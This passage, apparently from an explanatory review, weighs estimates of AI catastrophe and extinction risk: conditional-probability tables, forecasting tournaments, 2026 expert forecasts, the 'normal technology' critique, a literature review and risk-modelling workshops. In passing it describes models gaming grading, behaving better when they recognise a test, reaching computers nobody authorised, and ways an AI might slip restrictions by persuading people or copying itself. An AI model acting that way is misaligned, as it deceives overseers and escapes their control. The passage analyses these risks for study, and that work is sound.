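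The paper works this out for several imaginary people, who give each protection these chances of succeeding:

| Person | Scientific barriers | Ban | Harmless goals | Detection and shutdown | Chance that AI destroys humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Believer in harmless goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
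| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The pessimist rates the chance of destruction 6,561 times as high as the strong optimist does. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in the chance of survival. The pessimist puts the chance of survival at 34% and the strong optimist puts it at 99.99%, which differ by a factor of only about three.

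Someone who gives the pessimist and the strong optimist each a 50% chance of being right should arrive at an overall probability of 33%, the same as in the example of the race between states. They might have expected the moderate optimist's 6%. The probability is higher because uncertainty about whether the world is generally safe or generally dangerous has the same effect as a shared cause, making the protections likely to succeed or fail together.

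Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because they think all four protections face serious obstacles. Even someone who sees an 80% chance that scientific barriers or a ban will work must see a more than 75% chance that at least one of the other two will work if those fail, to keep the total risk under 5%. This calculation is useful for checking whether an optimist's estimates are consistent, but it doesn't show that such confidence would be unreasonable.

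The 5% is also not comparable with Carlsmith's estimate. It covers a few thousand years, and "destruction" includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The long period matters because a constant risk of just 0.1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of at least one disaster in a thousand years. If safety research halved that risk every year, the total would never exceed about 0.2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety would improve so steadily, because each new AI ability may bring a dangerous period before safeguards catch up.

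One protection can also weaken another, as when better detection and shutdown make a ban less likely. In one scenario from the paper, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans more powerful systems, and one of them destroys humanity in 2040. Cappelen and colleagues suggest preparing to use accidents and near misses to win support for a ban. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing an accident also prevents the harm it would have done.

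### What forecasters have said

We can also ask people to estimate the overall probability directly, rather than multiplying the probabilities of each step. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The two groups disagreed about the risk from AI and about the risk of catastrophe in general. The organisers had hoped that discussion and prizes would bring the groups' estimates closer together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they did not.

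By mid-2025, reality had settled 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. On AI, however, both groups had expected much less progress than there was, as the institute explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* These are the probabilities they had given to the scores that language models actually reached:

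| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

All three scores rose because language models improved, so the results are closer to one surprise than to three. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent would favor the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of about 17, which overstates the evidence. The results are a good reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress, but a weaker reason to reject their low estimate of extinction risk, because forecasters can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right that people would survive it.

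Several forecasters made new statements in autumn 2026, after AI had advanced much further. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) reports a talk by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety newsletter, September 2026) gives a personal estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. The researcher Ege Erdil gives his forecast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

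The table groups these forecasts and some older ones by type of event. Bales and colleagues report the capability forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and Carlsmith mentioned the 2008 survey in the discussion of his draft. The tournament's figures for AI come from a summary on Longterm Wiki.

| Kind of event | Date and forecaster | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2023, survey of published AI researchers | Superhuman general-purpose AI by 2047 | 50% |
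| Capability | January 2024, Metaculus | When human-level AI will arrive | 2032 |
| Capability | November 2026, Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Takeover | November 2026, Christiano | AI takeover within three years | "A high risk" |
| Extinction | 2008, survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | Extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 | 5% |
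| Extinction | 2022, median expert in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Extinction | 2022, median superforecaster in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Extinction | September 2026, Hubinger | Extinction within a decade | Above 10% |

Erdil's 20% is a forecast only of what AI will be able to do. If someone accepted it and thought that such an AI would take over in half of all cases, and that half of those takeovers would end in extinction, they would put the chance of this kind of takeover at 10% and of the resulting extinction at 5%. Someone else who accepted the 20% but trusted the safeguards could put the chance of takeover below 1%. Erdil also expects full automation later than many of his colleagues do, with a median date of 2040.

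Christiano did not say what probability he meant by "high risk", a phrase people use for anything from 5% to 80%. He calls the risk high because he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The companies' own tests support part of this, because some training has raised a model's score on one test without improving its behaviour elsewhere, but the tests do not show that such models would try to take over.

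The gap between Hubinger's estimate and those of the tournament's experts is larger than it looks, because his 10% covers only a decade. If each risk were spread evenly over its period, Hubinger's would be about 1% a year, more than 25 times the median expert's, which would be about 0.04%. Hubinger judges current models to be low-risk, as METR did in its October review, so most of his estimate must concern future models.

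None of these people has a track record of predicting catastrophes, and those who study AI risk are not a random sample. Carlsmith says that he mostly discusses AI risk with people who worry about it, and that this probably affects his judgement in ways he can't fully correct. People may also become alignment researchers because they already think the danger is high. Superforecasters are less affected by this selection, but most of them know less about AI. The forecasts are good evidence that informed people disagree and that many of them take the danger seriously, but not that any particular estimate is right.

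### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known general case against expecting a catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change the world. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread just as gradually, especially where mistakes can kill people, because organisations have to satisfy regulators and change how they work.

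Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. A system may be very good at planning and still have no authority over anything important. They argue that it would normally have to prove reliable in less important work before gaining that authority, and that a system that misread its instructions badly enough to threaten humanity would fail long before then. People also have many ways to control a system whose aims are imperfect, such as audits, monitoring, limits on access and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor add that competition does not always reward recklessness, since companies with poor safety records have stopped developing self-driving cars.

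If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will be adopted slowly, the ingredients of a catastrophe are much less likely to come together than they appear when listed. Slow adoption limits access and leaves time to repair weak control, and people learn from each accident before giving the next system more power. They think estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too poorly founded to guide policy, and recommend making society more resilient, which helps whichever forecast is right.

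Later events have weakened parts of the argument. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and the US military used Claude in a raid within nine months of the essay's publication. In the hacking tests of 2026, models reached real computers that nobody had decided to give them access to, so models can sometimes gain access without being formally adopted. A record of reliability is also less reassuring if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, as METR suspected one Claude model did.

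But the essay's main claim is about how quickly society gives AI power, so the rapid advances in AI's abilities do not refute it. No country has given AI control of its nuclear weapons. In the 2025 biology trial, AI advice did not help more beginners complete the core tasks. The normal-technology view is probably strongest where a disaster would require people to hand physical control to AI, and weakest for software that spreads by copying itself and for AI research inside a single company.

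### Hidden assumptions in 81 papers

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined how academics argue that AI poses an existential risk. They searched two large databases of scholarly journals in September 2024, found 233 publications, and kept 81 after removing duplicates and works that did not fit. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper in the final set.

Almost none of the papers in the review discussed what AI depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. Many treated AI's abilities as if they grew on their own. Many also assumed that machines would become conscious or self-aware simply by performing better, an assumption that philosophers and neuroscientists have disputed for decades. The papers often moved from ordinary AI to AGI without defining AGI.

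Bareis and colleagues are especially critical of numerical estimates. They found probabilities and thresholds throughout the literature, including an estimate that using language models as agents could reduce the risk of one kind of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Such figures make speculation look precise and make an author look like an expert on a future that nobody has seen. Presenting a figure that a particular measure is supposed to reduce is also an implicit demand to adopt that measure.

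This criticism is fair for many estimates, but less so for Carlsmith's, because he stated his doubts and gave a very wide range. But avoiding numbers can hide disagreement. Two people may both call a catastrophe "plausible" when one means 1% and the other means 50%.

The lack of attention to chips and data centres is a weakness, and it can make a danger look larger or smaller than it is. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose paper is one of the few exceptions, argues that limits on hardware and falling research productivity could stop AI from improving itself explosively. But dependence on chips also concentrates control of AI in the few companies that can buy enough of them. The point about consciousness matters less because, as Bales and colleagues note, the main argument about power-seeking AI does not assume that the AI is conscious.

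Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. Their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Bad arguments for a danger do not show that the danger is small. Their search also left out the technical reports and online essays where much of the debate takes place, and it ended two years ago, before companies had documented AI agents breaking into real systems.

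### Why a simple model may miss extinction

Researchers in other sciences often settle such disputes with a simplified model. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask what a model would have to contain to test the argument that AI could cause extinction. They study an extreme version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In this version, pursuing almost any goal without limit would end in human extinction. They take no position on whether this is true.

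A rocket example illustrates the method. Alice points her rocket at where the Moon is now, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot test Bob's argument, however accurate it is about rocket fuel. The model has to include the thing the argument is about, but it can be unrealistic in other ways.

To test the argument about extinction, a model needs at least these features:

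- **Human values are hard to define.** A model in which the AI simply chooses between actions called "help" and "harm" assumes the difficulty away.
- **The AI can change or dismantle almost anything in its surroundings**, because the argument is that it would use them as resources.
- **Something in the model represents human extinction.** Most computer games and test environments have nothing of the kind.
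- **The AI has some way around restrictions.** It might persuade people to act for it, copy itself, damage the barrier, or do something its designers had not foreseen.

Whoever builds the model must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate. But each feature makes the model more complicated, and researchers can prove what an AI would do only in a fairly simple model. The real world has every feature on the list, but nobody can solve it mathematically. A board game is much easier to analyse but lacks most of the features. Luuk's simulated world of 100 discoveries is useful for studying how quickly an AI learns, but it contains no people for the AI to harm.

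Settling the question by experiment instead would require building the very AI that might be dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction from AI could be "invisible" to current scientific methods whether or not the danger is real. If so, the lack of a convincing model is not evidence that the danger is either small or large, and it should also make the pessimists less confident.

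Researchers may be able to make progress by dividing the problem into smaller questions, such as whether a model resists being shut down, and studying each separately. The extreme claim assumes an AI with unlimited ability to pursue its goal, and such an AI may never exist.

### What risk models still lack

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a workshop where 22 experts focused on AI-assisted cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some kinds of loss of control.

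Risk models usually assume that events are independent, which can make a catastrophe look less likely than it is. A language model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from defenders. A risk model that treats these two abilities as independent will underestimate the chance that an attack succeeds, much as 6% was too low an estimate of the chance of all four ingredients in the example of the race.

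Most of these models also describe a single moment, with one likely method of attack and one set of defences, but defenders repair weaknesses and attackers change their methods, sometimes within hours. Modellers could include these reactions, but each one adds numbers that nobody knows well. The participants doubted that the extra detail was worthwhile when the data are so poor, since a complicated model can look more accurate than it is.

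No model covers every way that AI could cause harm, so adding up the scenarios it does cover may give only a lower bound on the total risk. That can be enough for choosing between two safeguards, but declaring a system safe requires some idea of how high the risk could be.

A test can show that an AI system has a dangerous ability, but not how often people will use it or how much damage would follow. Records of past cyberattacks seldom show whether the attackers used AI, and as AI becomes part of ordinary work, attacks made without it will become harder to find for comparison. Modellers fill these gaps with expert judgement, but few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Some researchers have used language models in place of experts, which is cheap but relies on the systems under investigation to estimate their own danger.

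The hardest problem is that nobody can check the models' final answers. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but there has never been an AI catastrophe, and the models are meant to help prevent one. Sensitivity tests can show whether a conclusion changes when an uncertain number changes, but not whether the model represents the world accurately.

The participants favoured using several models with different assumptions. If two models give estimates of expected damage that differ tenfold, but the same safeguard prevents most of the damage in both, a government can act on that shared result. The participants also thought that an organisation that helps a developer build a risk model should not later audit that model.

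Jackson and colleagues suggest that experiments could at least check individual steps. In the 2025 biology trial, for example, a risk model that used the trial designers' forecast for the AI group would have been wrong by a factor of about eight at that step. But the trial's result applies only to beginners using the AI of mid-2025. The workshop's participants therefore wanted modellers to record every assumption and its evidence, and to reconsider the assumptions whenever a much more capable AI system appears.
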